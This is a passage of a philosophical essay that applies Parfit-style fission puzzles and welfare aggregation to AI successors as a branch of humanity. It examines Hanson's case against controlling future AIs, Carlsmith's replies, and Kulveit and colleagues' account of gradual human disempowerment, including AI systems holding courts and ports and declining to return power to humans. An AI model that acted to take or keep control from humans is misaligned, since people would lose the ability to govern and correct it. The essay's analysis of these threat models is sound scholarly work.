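If only Lefty existed in Split B, Anna would have 10 followed by 90, which is better for her than 80. Adding Righty, whose life is also worth living, does not seem to make things worse for her, since she would have no reason to bribe the surgeon to drop the other half of her brain. So Split B is better for her than No Split. Split C seems better still, because it is more equal and has a higher total and average, so it is also better for Anna than No Split. But if Lefty and Righty each count for half, Split C is worth only 10 + 30 + 30 = 70, which is less than 80.

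Averaging gives worse results when lives are bad. Suppose that only Lefty will exist, with welfare −100. Anna can cause Righty to exist as well, but then Lefty will have −180 and Righty −10. The average rises from −100 to −95, so the change counts as an improvement under averaging, even though Lefty would suffer nearly twice as much and Righty would suffer too.

In *Prudential Longtermism*, Gustafsson and Kosonen give an example that also involves good lives. If someone has three simulated successors with welfare 13, 1 and 1, their average welfare is 5. If she has two, with welfare 13 and −1, the average is 6. Averaging therefore ranks adding one successor with a bad life above adding two whose lives are worth living.

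Jacob Ross's *Divided We Fall* (2014) presents a similar puzzle, which Noonan sets out in detail. A man called Clive has known nothing but torture. Surgeons can either replace half of his brain, after which he will suffer ten more years of torture, or divide him, after which one resulting person will suffer ten more years and the other nine. Nobody should think that division is better, but averaging implies that it is, because the average of 9.5 years is less than ten.

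Ross argues that the problem arises for anyone who thinks that people have a fundamental concern for their own future, including those who agree with Lewis that two people share the body before a division. He adds a coin toss that decides whether Lefty or Righty will suffer for ten years. Clive can then expect 9.5 years of torture if he divides and ten if he does not, so self-interest seems to favour dividing.

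Noonan replies that on Lewis's view no single person has that expectation. If the surgeons are going to divide Clive, two people are already there, and both know that one of them will suffer for ten years and the other for nine. Neither can think of himself apart from the other and ask "Will I be the one who suffers for ten years?" The coin only determines whether the longer torture goes with the left half of the brain or the right.

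This reply seems to defend Lewis's view, but it cannot defend averaging, which treats division as if it were a chance of becoming either person. Noonan does not dispute Ross's further claim that Parfit's view has counterintuitive results of its own in some cases of fission and fusion.

### Counting the best branch most

A reader commenting on Thornley's *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views* on the Effective Altruism Forum suggests counting only the best branch when no branch has negative welfare. In Benign A-Fission this gives 80 for No Split, 100 for Split B and 70 for Split C. The rule ranks Split B above No Split, as Thornley does, but it ranks Split C below Split B. It therefore places branches with 90 and 10 above branches with 60 each, even though Split C has the higher total and nobody in it is badly off.

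The comment leaves open how to treat branches with negative welfare. If the rule ignored them, the original person would have no reason to give up anything to spare Lefty from torture, as long as Righty was happy. If the rule counted them in full, a human branch could fall from 60 to zero without the loss counting at all, and then every further unit of loss would count in full.

The comment also describes a milder rule, which gives the best branch a weight of 1, the next best *r*, the next *r*², and so on, where *r* is between 0 and 1. The total cannot exceed 1/(1 − *r*) times the welfare of the best branch, however many branches there are. If *r* is a half, adding mediocre branches to the best one can at most double the total.

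When *r* is a half, futures A and B tie at 130, since A is worth 100 + 30 and B is worth 120 + 10. A higher *r* favours A, and a lower one favours B. In Benign A-Fission, the same value of *r* gives 105 for Split B and 100 for Split C, so both at least rank above No Split.

This milder rule and the best-branch rule give more direct support than averaging does to the claim that the AI branch's success lowers the weight of human losses. Both therefore conflict with the stronger intrinsicness principle. If *r* is a half, a human's broken leg would matter twice as much once the human branch had moved slightly ahead of the AI branch, even though neither the injury nor the person's connection to the past had changed.

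Valuing the total with diminishing returns also conflicts with the principle. If the original person valued his future in this way, then the happier Righty was going to be, the less he should give up to spare Lefty from torture. The square root is also undefined for negative totals, so anyone using it would need another formula for futures in which suffering outweighs happiness.

### What adding up costs

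The sum gives human welfare the same weight whatever happens on the AI branch. Gustafsson and Kosonen's argument in *Do Lefty and Righty Matter More Than Lefty Alone?* supports part of this view. Suppose Lefty lives for 40 good years and Righty for 20. The original person has everything he would have had if only Lefty had survived, plus a relation to Righty that would be good for him by itself, so this is at least as good for him as having Lefty alone. Giving Righty another 20 good years makes it better. Gustafsson and Kosonen conclude that two good lives are better for him than one, and that dividing into two people with good lives is better than ordinary survival.

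If the same is true of humanity, a thriving human branch would be a further gain even if the AI branch also thrived.

Someone can give each branch a fixed weight without adding up the value in each, since, as Gustafsson and Kosonen point out, the value of a whole need not equal the sum of the values of its parts. Some philosophers think, for example, that a very good life is better than any number of mediocre ones. Someone with that view might hold that the AI branch's greatest achievements are worth more than any amount of ordinary human contentment. Those achievements would then always outweigh human losses, even though the losses were not discounted.

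According to Thornley, Holtug (2010) holds in *Persons, Interests, and Justice* that a person's self-interest is the sum of the benefits to everyone to whom she has the relation that matters, after "appropriate" discounting. According to a *Review of Persons, Interests, and Justice*, this discount depends on how strong the psychological continuity and connectedness are. Holtug therefore discounts a branch if its link to the past is weak, but not because the other branch succeeds.

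This sort of discount is more likely to count against the AI branch. Suppose the human branch has full weight and the AI branch, being less strongly connected to present humanity, has weight *w*. Future A is then worth 60 + 100*w*, and the version of B in which AI systems have 150 is worth 20 + 150*w*. B is better only if *w* is more than 0.8. The human branch's link to present people would also weaken over the centuries. But Holtug is describing what people now have reason to want for themselves, and a weak link to them would not make a later human's pain less bad for her.

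The main problem with adding up is that a large number of branches can outweigh almost anything. In *Prudential Longtermism*, Gustafsson and Kosonen accept that adding up leads to a version of Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion: however good a person's branches are, it would be better for her to have a large enough number of branches with lives barely worth living. If humanity divided, enough mediocre AI branches could therefore outweigh the ruin of the human one.

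In *Utility Monsters for the Fission Age*, Briggs and Nolan (2015) show how much worse this gets if Lewis is right that people who will later separate already share a body. Six people are dividing a cherry pie. A sixth of the pie would give each of them 32 units of enjoyment, and each further slice adds half as much as the one before, so a person who ate the whole pie would get 63. One of them then mentions that doctors will divide her into a hundred people next week. If those hundred people already share her body, giving her the whole pie produces an extra 31 units for each of them, a total of 3,100, while the other five people lose a total of only 160.

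Averaging leads to the same conclusion, and it has even worse implications in another of Briggs and Nolan's cases. Lewis imagined Methuselah living for 969 years, with his psychology changing completely every 137 years. On Lewis's definition, each 137-year stretch of this life is a different person, and if time is infinitely divisible, there are infinitely many such stretches. Bill and Ted, who have ordinary lifespans, are only two people among infinitely many, so their welfare has no effect on the average. Averaging therefore implies that it would be right to make them toil for years in a mine to get Methuselah a birthday diamond.

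The human branch can lose nearly all its weight in an average over individuals if the AI branch is much larger. If there are a million AI systems for every human, human welfare has about a millionth of the weight it would have without them. If the number of humans stayed fixed, their weight would fall further each time the AI systems copied themselves.

Briggs and Nolan suggest that people who want to maximise welfare could add up the welfare of person-stages (people as they are at a particular time) instead of whole people. The woman with the fission appointment would then count once while the six are eating the pie. This removes the double counting before a division, but large numbers are still a problem afterwards, because a hundred people who have separated have a hundred times as many stages as one person.

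Their other example shows why this matters. A fission machine gives people chronic pain without lengthening their lives, but total well-being rises with each division because each of the two resulting people is slightly more than half as well off as an undivided person would have been. An ethics committee that cared only about the total would have to let a doctor keep dividing a dying patient until the resulting lives were barely worth living.

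### Whether the AI branch consists of extra people

Many person-affecting views imply that AI systems' happiness counts for less than that of people who already exist, which is one way to stop large numbers of AI systems from outweighing human losses. On these views, how much someone's welfare matters morally depends on whether she exists now, or will exist whatever we choose. They treat other people as "extra" and typically hold that nobody has to create extra happy people. These views are popular partly because they avoid the Repugnant Conclusion.

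Thornley argues that division poses a dilemma for person-affecting views. Suppose Anna can either live a life at welfare 80 or have welfare 70 before dividing into Lefty and Righty, who will each have 100. If Lefty and Righty count as extra people, the stricter person-affecting views forbid the division and the more lenient ones merely permit it. Yet division seems better for Anna, the only person who exists either way, and Lefty and Righty would have wonderful lives. A view meant to be about what is good for people should therefore require it.

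Treating only Lefty or only Righty as extra would be arbitrary, and treating each as half extra brings back the problem with halved weights in Benign A-Fission. The remaining option is to treat neither as extra. Most person-affecting views add up the welfare of people who are not extra, so they would then have to prefer dividing everyone into a vast number of people with lives barely worth living. They could also require someone to create a new happy person by division rather than relieve someone else's suffering. And if humans reproduced by dividing, the present generation might have to give up nearly everything good in life to raise the chance of a long future by less than one in a million.

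Someone might reply that these results are easier to accept than the originals, since dividing into many people is good for the person who divides. Thornley answers that this doesn't help a different person whose suffering goes unrelieved. Thornley admits to having no more arguments about the long-shot sacrifice, but finds little comfort in the thought that the people who benefit would be one's own successors. A defender could also stop adding up welfare, but defenders of impersonal views, which ignore whether people are extra, could do the same.

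If AI successors are related to present people as Lefty and Righty are to Anna, a person-affecting view cannot easily set aside their happiness as that of additional beings. It can do so if the successors are more like humanity's children, and human losses are then harder to outweigh.

Person-affecting views can still leave later humans with very little standing. Futures A and B would probably contain different human beings, because different people would meet and have children. Some person-affecting views match people across futures only if they are the same people. On these views, the humans born in either future count as extra, and there is nothing wrong with bringing about people whose welfare is 20 instead of other people whose welfare would be 60. These views would have the same implication if nobody had ever built AI.

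## What the people in the human branch can claim

Before My Division, Parfit can look forward to both Lefty's life and Righty's. Afterwards, Lefty can look forward only to his own. If Lefty then loses his job, telling him that Parfit's prospects were good doesn't help. People alive before AI successors exist are in something like Parfit's position, since they can care about both branches as ways for humanity to go on. People who live after the split belong to one branch or the other, and those on the human branch can't look forward to the AI branch's future as their own. An argument that should reassure people before the split may therefore give no comfort to those who have to live with the result.

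### Hanson's argument that AIs are our descendants

The economist Robin Hanson argues from the standpoint of people alive before the split. In his contribution to *Is AI Like the Internet, or Something Stranger?* (Brin, Hanson and Godwin, 2024), he compares the arrival of AI to people leaving Earth. Some humans may one day live in space, and people on Earth might then see them as rivals and want to fight them. Hanson thinks it would make little sense for people today to prevent this by keeping everyone on Earth, because both groups would be their descendants. He sees AIs as descendants too, who will spread out into a space of possible minds.

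The argument has roughly these steps:

1. Evolution has given creatures two ways of treating others. They are wary of rivals who exist alongside them, and indulgent towards their descendants, even very different ones.
2. A descendant is any later thing that inherits one's features, with or without DNA.
3. AIs as capable as humans will inherit many human features through culture.
4. Such AIs do not exist yet.
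5. So for people alive now, they are descendants and not rivals.
6. People should indulge their descendants, even those who will have different values, grow more powerful and win conflicts with them.
7. So people alive now should not try to enslave or control future AIs for the sake of future biological humans.

Hanson insists that he means "descendant" literally in step 2, though many people would object to that step. *Who Are Your "Descendants"?* takes its definition from a general theory of natural selection in which DNA is only one way to pass on features. A thing's descendants are the similar later things it causes, which tend to cause further similar things. If you kick a pebble and it knocks other pebbles in the same direction, those pebbles are your descendants, though not valuable ones, because they share few features with you and soon stop. A computer virus that can vary its copies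 might start a longer line of descendants. If you write a novel that leads other authors to write similar ones, both the authors and their novels are your descendants. Hanson thinks advanced AIs would be much better descendants than these, because they are inheriting as much of human culture as they can.

Hanson's definition of a descendant even covers a later version of the same thing, because that version is similar and comes later. A woman's future self, her daughter and a novelist who imitates her would all be her descendants, but she survives only as her future self. The AI branch could therefore meet Hanson's definition without passing the lone-survivor test.

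One of Hanson's readers asked why anyone should care about having AI descendants. Many people care about their biological descendants out of instinct and tradition, and calling AIs "descendants" does not extend that concern to them. Hanson appeals to evolution in his Quillette essay *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children*, writing that fighting one's descendants because they are strange would be "a huge evolutionary mistake". But natural selection also works against couples who choose not to have children, and few people would say that this makes their choice a mistake. Step 6 therefore needs a moral argument, and perhaps the best one is that good parents let their children become different from them.

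Future biological humans are our descendants too, and good parents also try to stop one child from ruining another, so step 7 does not clearly follow. A mother who expects her sons to quarrel over the farm can write a careful will without treating either as an enemy. Hanson thinks the descendants most worth indulging are those who inherit more of our features, most need our support, do least harm to other descendants and are likely to spread widely. AI successors would probably spread furthest, but disempowered humans would need more support.

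Hanson's one exception in Quillette is that some hostility to space travel might make sense for people who expect their own descendants to be less suited to space than other people's. That would apply to only some families, but with AI it would apply to almost everyone, because nobody's biological children will grow up to be AI systems.

The argument also stops applying once AIs as capable as humans exist, because step 4 will then be false. Hanson accepts that once Earth people and space people coexist, it might make sense to promote one's own side. So even if he is right about people alive beforehand, someone born later into the human branch can stand up for humans without making the mistake he describes.

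### Carlsmith's replies

Hanson also accuses people who worry about AI of "othering" the AIs, or treating them as a hostile out-group because they are different. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith reconstructs the accusation in three steps:

1. People who worry about AI fear future AIs more than future humans. They think AIs are more likely to kill everyone, overthrow governments and violate property rights, and more likely to have values that would make the future almost worthless.
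2. Neither of these beliefs is true.
3. So the extra fear is arbitrary partiality towards one's own group.

Carlsmith thinks the dispute depends on step 2. Hanson defends it partly by arguing that AIs will resemble humans, because they will have to fit into roles humans now fill, and that laws and social incentives will restrain AIs as they restrain people. Carlsmith replies that an AI trained to fit into the human economy need not have human values. He also thinks Hanson assumes too readily that the laws protecting humans will hold once AIs have most of the hard power. Humans on a disempowered branch would depend on those laws.

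In a 2012 reply to two AI researchers, Hanson argued that such worries depend little on how artificial humanity's descendants are. LessWrong reprints the reply as *2012 Robin Hanson comment on "Intelligence Explosion"*. A LessWrong reader objected that although human generations differ in values, later ones do not typically have both the power and the desire to exterminate earlier ones.

Hanson's other defence of step 2 is that future humans will also be very different from people today. Values have changed dramatically since ancient Greece, and he thinks competition and accident explain the change better than reasoning does. He expects values to keep changing this way with or without AI. In an interview for The Trajectory podcast's series on "worthy successors", he warned that the present world order will probably collapse and be replaced by a more adaptive one unless it changes course.

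Carlsmith suspects that Hanson overestimates how horrified the Greeks would be by modern values after thinking them through, but supposes for the sake of argument that Hanson is right. If human values would drift until the future was worthless by present standards, people who care about the future would have reason to exert more control over it.

Hanson suggests we are glad that the Greeks did not try to replace us with people more like themselves. Carlsmith replies that almost any being is glad of the process that gave it its values. Even beings that wanted to maximise suffering would be glad nobody had prevented them from existing. He thinks a better test is whether the Greeks, on reflection, would be glad of how later values turned out. If someone could have explained to Aristotle why slavery is wrong, he might have been glad that later people abolished it. Even so, Carlsmith shares some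 of Hanson's discomfort about controlling what future people value.

Carlsmith's point about the Greeks also applies to the human branch. If AI-run schools raised children to be content with having no say in how they were governed, the children would probably be glad of their upbringing, but their gladness would not show that they had lost nothing.

### Choices made before the split

Even if nearly everyone alive today voted to let AI systems run the world, later humans could object to the result. Parfit (1973), in *Later selves and moral principles*, observed that most people do not think their commitments bind their children. He was suggesting that a person's commitments might not bind her later selves either, but the objection needs only the point about children. Countries do hold citizens to constitutions written before they were born, but this is easier to justify when the citizens can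 amend the constitution, which disempowered humans could not do.

Parfit pointed out an asymmetry in promises. A man can promise a friend to help her and all her later selves, just as he can promise to help her children. It is less clear that he can promise that his own later selves will help, because he may be able to bind only his present self. If AI systems can make promises, people alive now might get them to promise to look after later humans, who would then have a claim without having to negotiate it. But people alive now could not give up later humans' claims for them. The asymmetry could also work against later humans, because the AI systems that made the promise might not be able to bind their successors.

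In one of Parfit's examples, a young socialist in nineteenth-century Russia will inherit vast estates. He intends to give the land to the peasants but fears that his ideals will fade. He signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent, and he makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks for it. In middle age, he asks for her consent. Parfit thought she might plausibly believe that her husband cannot release her from the promise, because she made it to the young man she married.

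People who identified with the AI branch might similarly ask AI systems to promise never to return power to humans, even if later humans wanted it. But the Russian was giving away his own inheritance, whereas later humans' say over their own lives does not belong to their ancestors. Parfit contrasts the Russian with a general who orders his troops to attack at dawn and to disregard any later order. If the general then orders a retreat, the troops should retreat. Later humans would have at least as good a claim to authority over their own affairs as their ancestors had, so their request for power should override the promise, as the general's second order overrides his first.

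A woman born after the split might take comfort in learning why her great-grandparents had voted for it, if she found their reasons convincing, but she would take none in learning only that they had been content.

### Gains to one person and losses to another

A woman who has a painful operation gets something in return for the pain if she then enjoys twenty years of good health, but not if someone else does. The philosopher John Rawls thought that utilitarians ignore this difference. *The Separateness of Persons Objection* reports that he accused them of extending to society "the principle of choice for one man" and "conflating all persons into one".

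Nozick objected to sacrificing one person for the good of society. In a passage from *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* reproduced by SuperSummary, he argued that such a sacrifice involves only individual people, one who loses and others who gain, and that talk of an overall social good hides this. The person who loses "does not get some overbalancing good from his sacrifice". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy*, he held that individuals have rights that limit what any person or group may do to them, even without a government or social contract.

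Talk of humanity's overall good can also obscure the fact that one branch's gains do not compensate the other for its losses. Someone might say that humanity lost influence on one branch and gained far more on the other, as if a single being had made a good bargain. Parfit discusses David Gauthier's charge that maximising welfare for mankind means supposing that "mankind is a super-person". Utilitarians can deny this, because they need only believe that less suffering is better than more. But it is hard to see how humanity could be compensated for its losses on one branch unless it were something like a super-person. Even then, division would leave two super-persons, and gains to one would not compensate the other.

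Parfit distinguished two claims that critics of utilitarianism often run together. The first is that benefits to one person cannot compensate another for a burden. Parfit thought this clearly true, except that benefits to people we love can compensate us. The second is that one person's burden can never be morally outweighed by mere benefits to someone else. Utilitarians can consistently accept the first claim and deny the second, because saying that a benefit outweighs a burden doesn't imply that the same person gets both. The AI branch's gains might therefore outweigh a human's loss without compensating her.

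### If a life is less unified than it seems

Parfit imagined imposing a hardship on a child to see what his view of personal identity implies for the separateness of persons. The hardship would lead to a greater benefit, either for the same child as an adult or for someone else, such as his younger brother. Most people think it matters who benefits. If the child himself will benefit later, the hardship at least does not seem unfair.

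Someone who accepts Parfit's view could give principles of fairness a wider scope. The child may be so weakly connected to the adult he becomes that the later benefit does not fully compensate him, so the hardship may be unfair even if it is for his own later good. Or they could give these principles less weight. If the fact that the child and the adult are one person is less deep than it seems, so is the fact that the brothers are two people, and it matters less which of them benefits.

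Parfit thought his view supported both changes and made utilitarianism more plausible, but he still found it implausible to give fairness no weight. Thomas Nagel argued that only the scope should change. Adams (1989), in *Should Ethics Be Impersonal*, strongly opposed Parfit's case for a more impersonal morality.

Widening the scope of distributive principles would help humans on a disempowered branch. If a benefit to an adult may not compensate the child he once was, a benefit to an AI system can hardly compensate a human who has no psychological continuity with it. It would also be hard to tell later humans that they have no complaint because humans have already had their turn at running the world. Parfit discussed a similar case, in which a man enjoys years of luxury before he divides, and Lefty, one of the two resulting people, then gets less than a fair share. Parfit thought that if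 Lefty is not the man who enjoyed the luxury, one can reasonably deny that it compensates him, even though he seems to remember it. A woman born after the split would not even seem to remember the years of human power, which makes it harder to claim that they compensate her.

Giving fairness less weight would make it easier for AI gains to outweigh human losses, but equally for human gains to outweigh AI losses, or for one human's gains to outweigh another's losses. AI successors would get no special advantage from having come from humanity, since visitors from another planet would benefit just as much.

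Parfit also compared people's lives to the histories of nations. Suppose we can help only one of two nations, and can relieve more suffering in the one that was more fortunate in earlier centuries. Most people would not help the other nation just to even out suffering across the two histories, because they care about the people who are suffering and do not treat nations as the units that matter. By the same reasoning, a good result for both branches together need not be good for any particular human.

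### Ruth, Daniel and Mina

How much the AI branch's success means to someone depends partly on when she was born and what she cares about. Imagine a town whose harbour board used to decide who could moor there and what to build on the quay. AI systems now make these decisions well, and the board meets twice a year to hear about them. Ruth and her brother Daniel sat on the board before the split. Ruth's granddaughter Mina, born afterwards, sits on it now. The AI branch's success benefits one of them if it makes that person's own life go better, and it is a consolation if it gives that person reason to mind the loss less.

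All three benefit from the AI systems' medicine, but that benefit doesn't depend on fission. A cure would help them just as much if it came from machines with no connection to humanity.

Ruth spent her career translating poetry, and AI systems learned from her translations. She sees them as carrying on a tradition she belongs to, and their poems delight her. Their success consoles her, and it may also benefit her, if people's lives go better when what they worked for turns out well. It might even compensate her for losing her influence, as a child's success can compensate a parent for a sacrifice. But Ruth can accept this exchange only for herself. Her consolation might also be mistaken, if the AI systems cared nothing for poetry and only produced it on request.

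Ruth should not expect to leave much of herself in the AI branch. Hanson (2016), in *Human Legacies When Robots Rule The Earth*, compares influencing the distant future to disturbing a river to affect someone miles downstream. Most disturbances disappear, and making more creatures like oneself has worked best. He thinks particular people could greatly influence emulations of their own brains. Ruth's translations are a tiny part of what AI systems learn from, so her influence would be far weaker than theirs.

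Daniel repaired boats and has no attachment to the AI systems. Humanity is as strongly connected to the AI branch in his case as in Ruth's, but to him that branch's success is like the success of strangers. Ruth might say he has reason to be consoled whether he feels it or not, just as a careless young man has reason to save for old age. But the young man will get to spend his savings, whereas Daniel will not live any AI system's life. He may have reason to be glad that humanity's projects continue, and Ruth could fairly try to persuade him of this. If she succeeded, he would at most gain a consolation he has so far refused, without being compensated for what he lost.

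Mina was born after humanity divided into the two branches. Shared descent from one civilisation does not by itself make the AI branch's success a benefit to her. She may be fond of the AI system that taught her to read and glad when it does well, but she would be just as glad for a human teacher.

It is also harder for Mina to complain about the split itself. Her parents met on a course that AI systems organised, so she would not have been born without the split. If her life is worth living, she cannot easily say that the split was worse for her. Parfit (2017) discusses the principle that an act "cannot be wrong if this act would be worse for no one", which might imply that nobody wronged her by causing the split. But he points out that such principles also imply that it would not be worse if there were no people at all.

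Mina does not need to settle this to complain about her present situation. The AI systems could give the harbour board its powers back tomorrow, and she would still be the same person. If they refuse, their choice affects someone who already exists, and she can ask them to justify it.

Hanson expects that in a world run by brain emulations, most humans would live in comfortable retirement on their investments. He hopes the emulations would leave them in peace, just as people today rarely kill retirees and take their property. This comparison fits Ruth and Daniel better than Mina, who would be retired from birth.

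Mina might also have a good claim but no way to press it. In a 2025 interview published by Robert Wiblin, David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, argues that citizens who could no longer contribute to the economy would have only activism left. He thinks governments that restricted civil liberties might then have an advantage over those that tried to preserve them.

### Counting everyone's welfare equally

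On an impartial view, Mina's loss might be outweighed even if it could not be compensated. *Introduction: Utilitarianism and Interests* quotes the philosopher Peter Singer's principle that we should "give equal weight in our moral deliberations to the like interests" of everyone our actions affect. If AI systems have interests, the principle applies to them too, whatever they are made of and wherever they came from.

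Suppose that returning the harbour to Mina's board would delay repairs that a million AI systems need, and each of them would lose a year of a good life as a result. An impartial person could reasonably decide against Mina. Her loss would count as much as a similar loss to anyone else, but the AI systems' combined loss would outweigh it. A passage in *Reading Nozick* (1981), a collection of essays, defends weighing one person's interests against another's without relying on any "silly idea of a social entity". Most people believe that it is better for ten people to receive a benefit than for one to, and better for one person to benefit greatly than for another to benefit slightly.

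This argument does not depend on fission. An impartial person would decide the same way if the million AI systems had come from another star, as long as their lives were equally good. She needs to know whether AI systems have welfare and how much they would lose. She also has to decide whether having no say is bad for Mina even if Mina is content, or only if it makes her unhappy.

An impartial person can also side with Mina. If the AI systems could make her life better by letting her board decide what to build on the quay, and would give up almost nothing by doing so, they ought to let it decide. Mina would not have to show that humans deserve priority over AI systems, and Ruth's contentment would not be a reason to refuse her.

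## Control and resources that two branches cannot both hold

After Parfit's My Division, the two resulting people, Lefty and Righty, might turn up for work at the same desk. Each remembers accepting the job, buying the flat and marrying the same woman. They can't both have the desk, although both can keep these memories for the rest of their lives. They might each work half the week, or sell the flat and split the money. Their wife would decide for herself whether to stay with either of them.

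### One job, one home and one partner

Parfit noticed that planning ahead would not always prevent such quarrels. He imagined being torn between an unpleasant duty and a wish to elope with someone who wants only one companion. He could plan for Lefty to do the duty while Righty elopes, but Lefty would wake up just as keen to elope. The two would have to compete, and the loser might grudgingly do the duty. Parfit added that it might be "unpleasantly uncanny" to live in a world with someone exactly like oneself. He thought such drawbacks arise "not because something is missing, but because division brings too much", and that none makes division anything like death.

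Peter Unger thought division also involved a loss of focus. A person's plans and hopes normally concern one future life. After a division there are two such lives, and neither is *the* continuation of the old one, even if both people have excellent jobs and happy marriages. Parfit reported that because of this loss, Unger would not accept that the relation to each resulting person contains everything that matters. Savage describes a similar reaction, which the philosopher Marvin Belzer called the "unity reaction". On this view, a person can identify with only one future being, whether or not that being is strictly identical with her.

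Unger (2000), in *The Survival of the Sentient*, took the stricter view that if neither resulting person is you, concern for yourself alone gives you no reason to care about either, though you might have other attitudes that are natural extensions of self-concern. The same essay proposes a test for who someone is. Would you, for purely selfish reasons, accept considerable pain before an operation to spare the person who wakes up far greater pain? Unger used the test on brain transplants, but we can also apply it to Lefty. Many people would probably accept the pain for Lefty's sake, and would find it hard to say that their motive was anything other than selfish. If so, most of the concern survives division, even if it becomes less focused.

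Humanity would lose less focus by dividing than a person would, because it has never had a single plan for its future. Its countries and religions have pursued incompatible plans for thousands of years. Quarrels over things that two branches cannot both have, like the desk and the flat, are a better guide to what might go wrong if humanity divided.

### Goods that both branches can have

Economists call a good rival if one person's use of it leaves less for others. Bread is rival, but much of what AI successors would inherit from humanity is not. If they learn Bach's fugues, the history of Peru or the proof that there are infinitely many primes, humans can still know them. Both branches could have all of humanity's knowledge and art, and each could enjoy what the other added.

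Land, energy and raw materials are rival, meaning that one party's use leaves less for others, but people can divide them. If a river valley becomes a site for data centres, nobody can farm it, though there may be other valleys. The final say over a shared institution is harder to divide, because at most one side can have it on any one question at any one time. Suppose humans and AI systems disagree about whether a port should expand. They could take turns deciding, or each could have a veto, in which case neither would have the final say and the port would stay as it is.

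To defend division, Parfit imagined a community where all children are twins and a child who grows up without a sibling suffers psychological damage. Parents there believe that every child needs a twin. When some of them start having triplets, they should not be upset that these children have no twin, because what matters is having at least one sibling. Parfit thought that, in the same way, what matters to someone about to divide is having at least one continuer.

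A third child does not stop the other two from being siblings. But if the parents of triplets own a small farm that can support only two adults, one of the triplets will have to leave, even though all three are still siblings. Parfit's question of how a double success could be a failure is easy to answer when success means getting the farm, because the farm cannot support everyone.

Parfit claimed in a note to the same essay that, in his examples, anyone who keeps what gives reason for special concern about the future also keeps what makes survival good. This is plausible for My Division, because Lefty can find another job. It would not be plausible if Righty got everything that made the original life worth living, because Lefty would then have survived as fully as Righty but with little of what makes survival good.

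Disempowerment is mostly the loss of rival goods. When AI systems gain the final say over courts, ports and armies that humans also live under, humans lose it. "Double success" may therefore describe what happens to mathematics and music in a divided humanity fairly well, but what happens to government poorly. It also matters which of the AI branch's achievements someone finds consoling, because the AI branch can write symphonies without taking anything from humans, but it cannot gain control of the courts without humans losing it.

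Some power can be gained without taking it from anyone else. If AI systems learn to deflect asteroids, for example, they gain an ability that nobody had before. The AI branch could presumably also write symphonies and run its own affairs without running the humans' affairs. If so, it could flourish without disempowering humans, and the humans' loss would need some other justification.

### Whether the AI branch's power is also humanity's

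Someone who thinks that humanity survives in the AI branch might say that power has only moved from one branch of humanity to the other, as a family's money might move from one cousin to another, so humanity has not lost it.

In the late sixth century, the Roman emperor lived in Constantinople and his governor in Italy lived in Ravenna. The city of Rome had shrunk to a small fraction of its former size. A baker there could truthfully say that Romans still ruled much of the Mediterranean, since the people in Constantinople called themselves Romans and had a good claim to the name. But she had no influence over how they used their power.

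Power that someone else exercises can still belong to a person in a stronger sense if that person can take it back. A member of parliament votes on laws that most of her constituents never read, but her power is partly theirs because they can remove her. This depends little on shared history. A foreign-born manager exercises the shareholders' power if they can dismiss him, while a founder's grandson whom nobody can dismiss exercises only his own. The AI branch's power could count as the human branch's own if humans could take it back, but then they would not be disempowered.

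People alive before the split might care less about this. If they wanted power mainly to end malaria or preserve the rainforests, and AI successors did both, they would have got what they wanted. But power also lets people change their aims, and it protects them if those in charge turn out to have different priorities. Successors who began with every human aim could keep fulfilling those aims long after the humans had changed their minds.

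### How influence would pass to AI systems

Kulveit and colleagues argue that humans now keep the economy, culture and the state in line with their interests in two ways. Some of this control is deliberate, as when people vote, strike or boycott a company. The rest exists because these systems need people to work and think for them. In their example, a cup of coffee depends on farmers, scientists, drivers and baristas, most of whom work to earn money for things they want. The economy serves people without anyone directing it to, because people are on both sides of nearly every transaction. Kulveit and colleagues think this second kind of control matters more and is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen an economy without it.

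AI could remove this dependence without any system trying to seize power, through decisions that may each be sensible for whoever makes them. A firm that requires human approval for every investment may lose to one that lets AI systems decide. Training a human expert takes years, but a company can copy an AI system for the cost of the computers. Employers must also follow rules on wages, safety and social security that don't apply to AI. And if people expect AI to take over a profession, fewer will train for it, which makes the takeover more likely.

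In culture, AI systems would become a cheaper and better source of art, and even of companionship, than humans. Until now, a culture that stopped its people from working, or persuaded them to die, has tended to lose out to others. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a mostly sceptical response to this argument, calls it a great point that this limit would disappear once societies no longer needed human labour.

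States that live on taxes from AI profits would have less reason to listen to their citizens. Politicians might still pass the laws, while AI systems advised them, drafted the text and interpreted it afterwards. Kulveit and colleagues point out that even the worst regimes in history depended on people and eventually collapsed if they failed to meet people's basic needs. A state run by AI systems would not depend on people in this way, so it could survive without meeting those needs.

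These changes could also reinforce one another. Companies could spend the profits from replacing workers on lobbying and shaping public opinion, which would make it harder for voters to use the state to protect their jobs. Kulveit and colleagues write that nobody has a "concrete plausible plan" for stopping the process.

The human branch might not last, because it would compete with the AI branch for goods that both cannot use at once. AI systems could outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, making necessities unaffordable even as the economy grew. If AI systems used these resources more productively, there would be constant pressure to transfer resources to them. Businesses might also stop maintaining the farms and supply chains that people depend on, since people would account for a shrinking share of spending. The human branch can lose much of its influence and still live well,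 but only as long as someone keeps supplying it with food and electricity.

### Humans who live on capital

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* finds the economic part of this argument unconvincing. Humans would stop earning wages, but some would still own the land, the companies and the computers. These owners would receive all income if AI systems earned nothing. If AI systems did earn wages, competition might drive those wages down to the systems' running costs, because more systems are so easy to make. Humans could also tax AI income at more than 50 per cent. People with most of the money would then decide which films and friendships were worth producing, even if AI systems produced them all.

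Ian Turner, commenting on the Effective Altruism Forum, raised a difficulty for replies of this kind. If AI systems can own capital and manage it better than humans do, they will eventually own nearly all of it. Some invented figures show how fast this might happen. Suppose humans start with 90 per cent of the world's capital and AI systems with 10 per cent. Human capital grows by 5 per cent a year and AI capital by 8 per cent. The human share after *t* years is then

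0.9 × 1.05ᵗ / (0.9 × 1.05ᵗ + 0.1 × 1.08ᵗ)

The human share of wealth would fall to a half after 78 years and to 1 per cent after about 240. Yet after 78 years humans would own 45 times as much as they did at the start.

This argument depends entirely on the gap in growth rates, which might not exist. Humans could have AI systems invest for them and earn the same returns. Any gap would then depend on whether humans spend a larger share of their income on needs such as food than AI systems spend on electricity and hardware.

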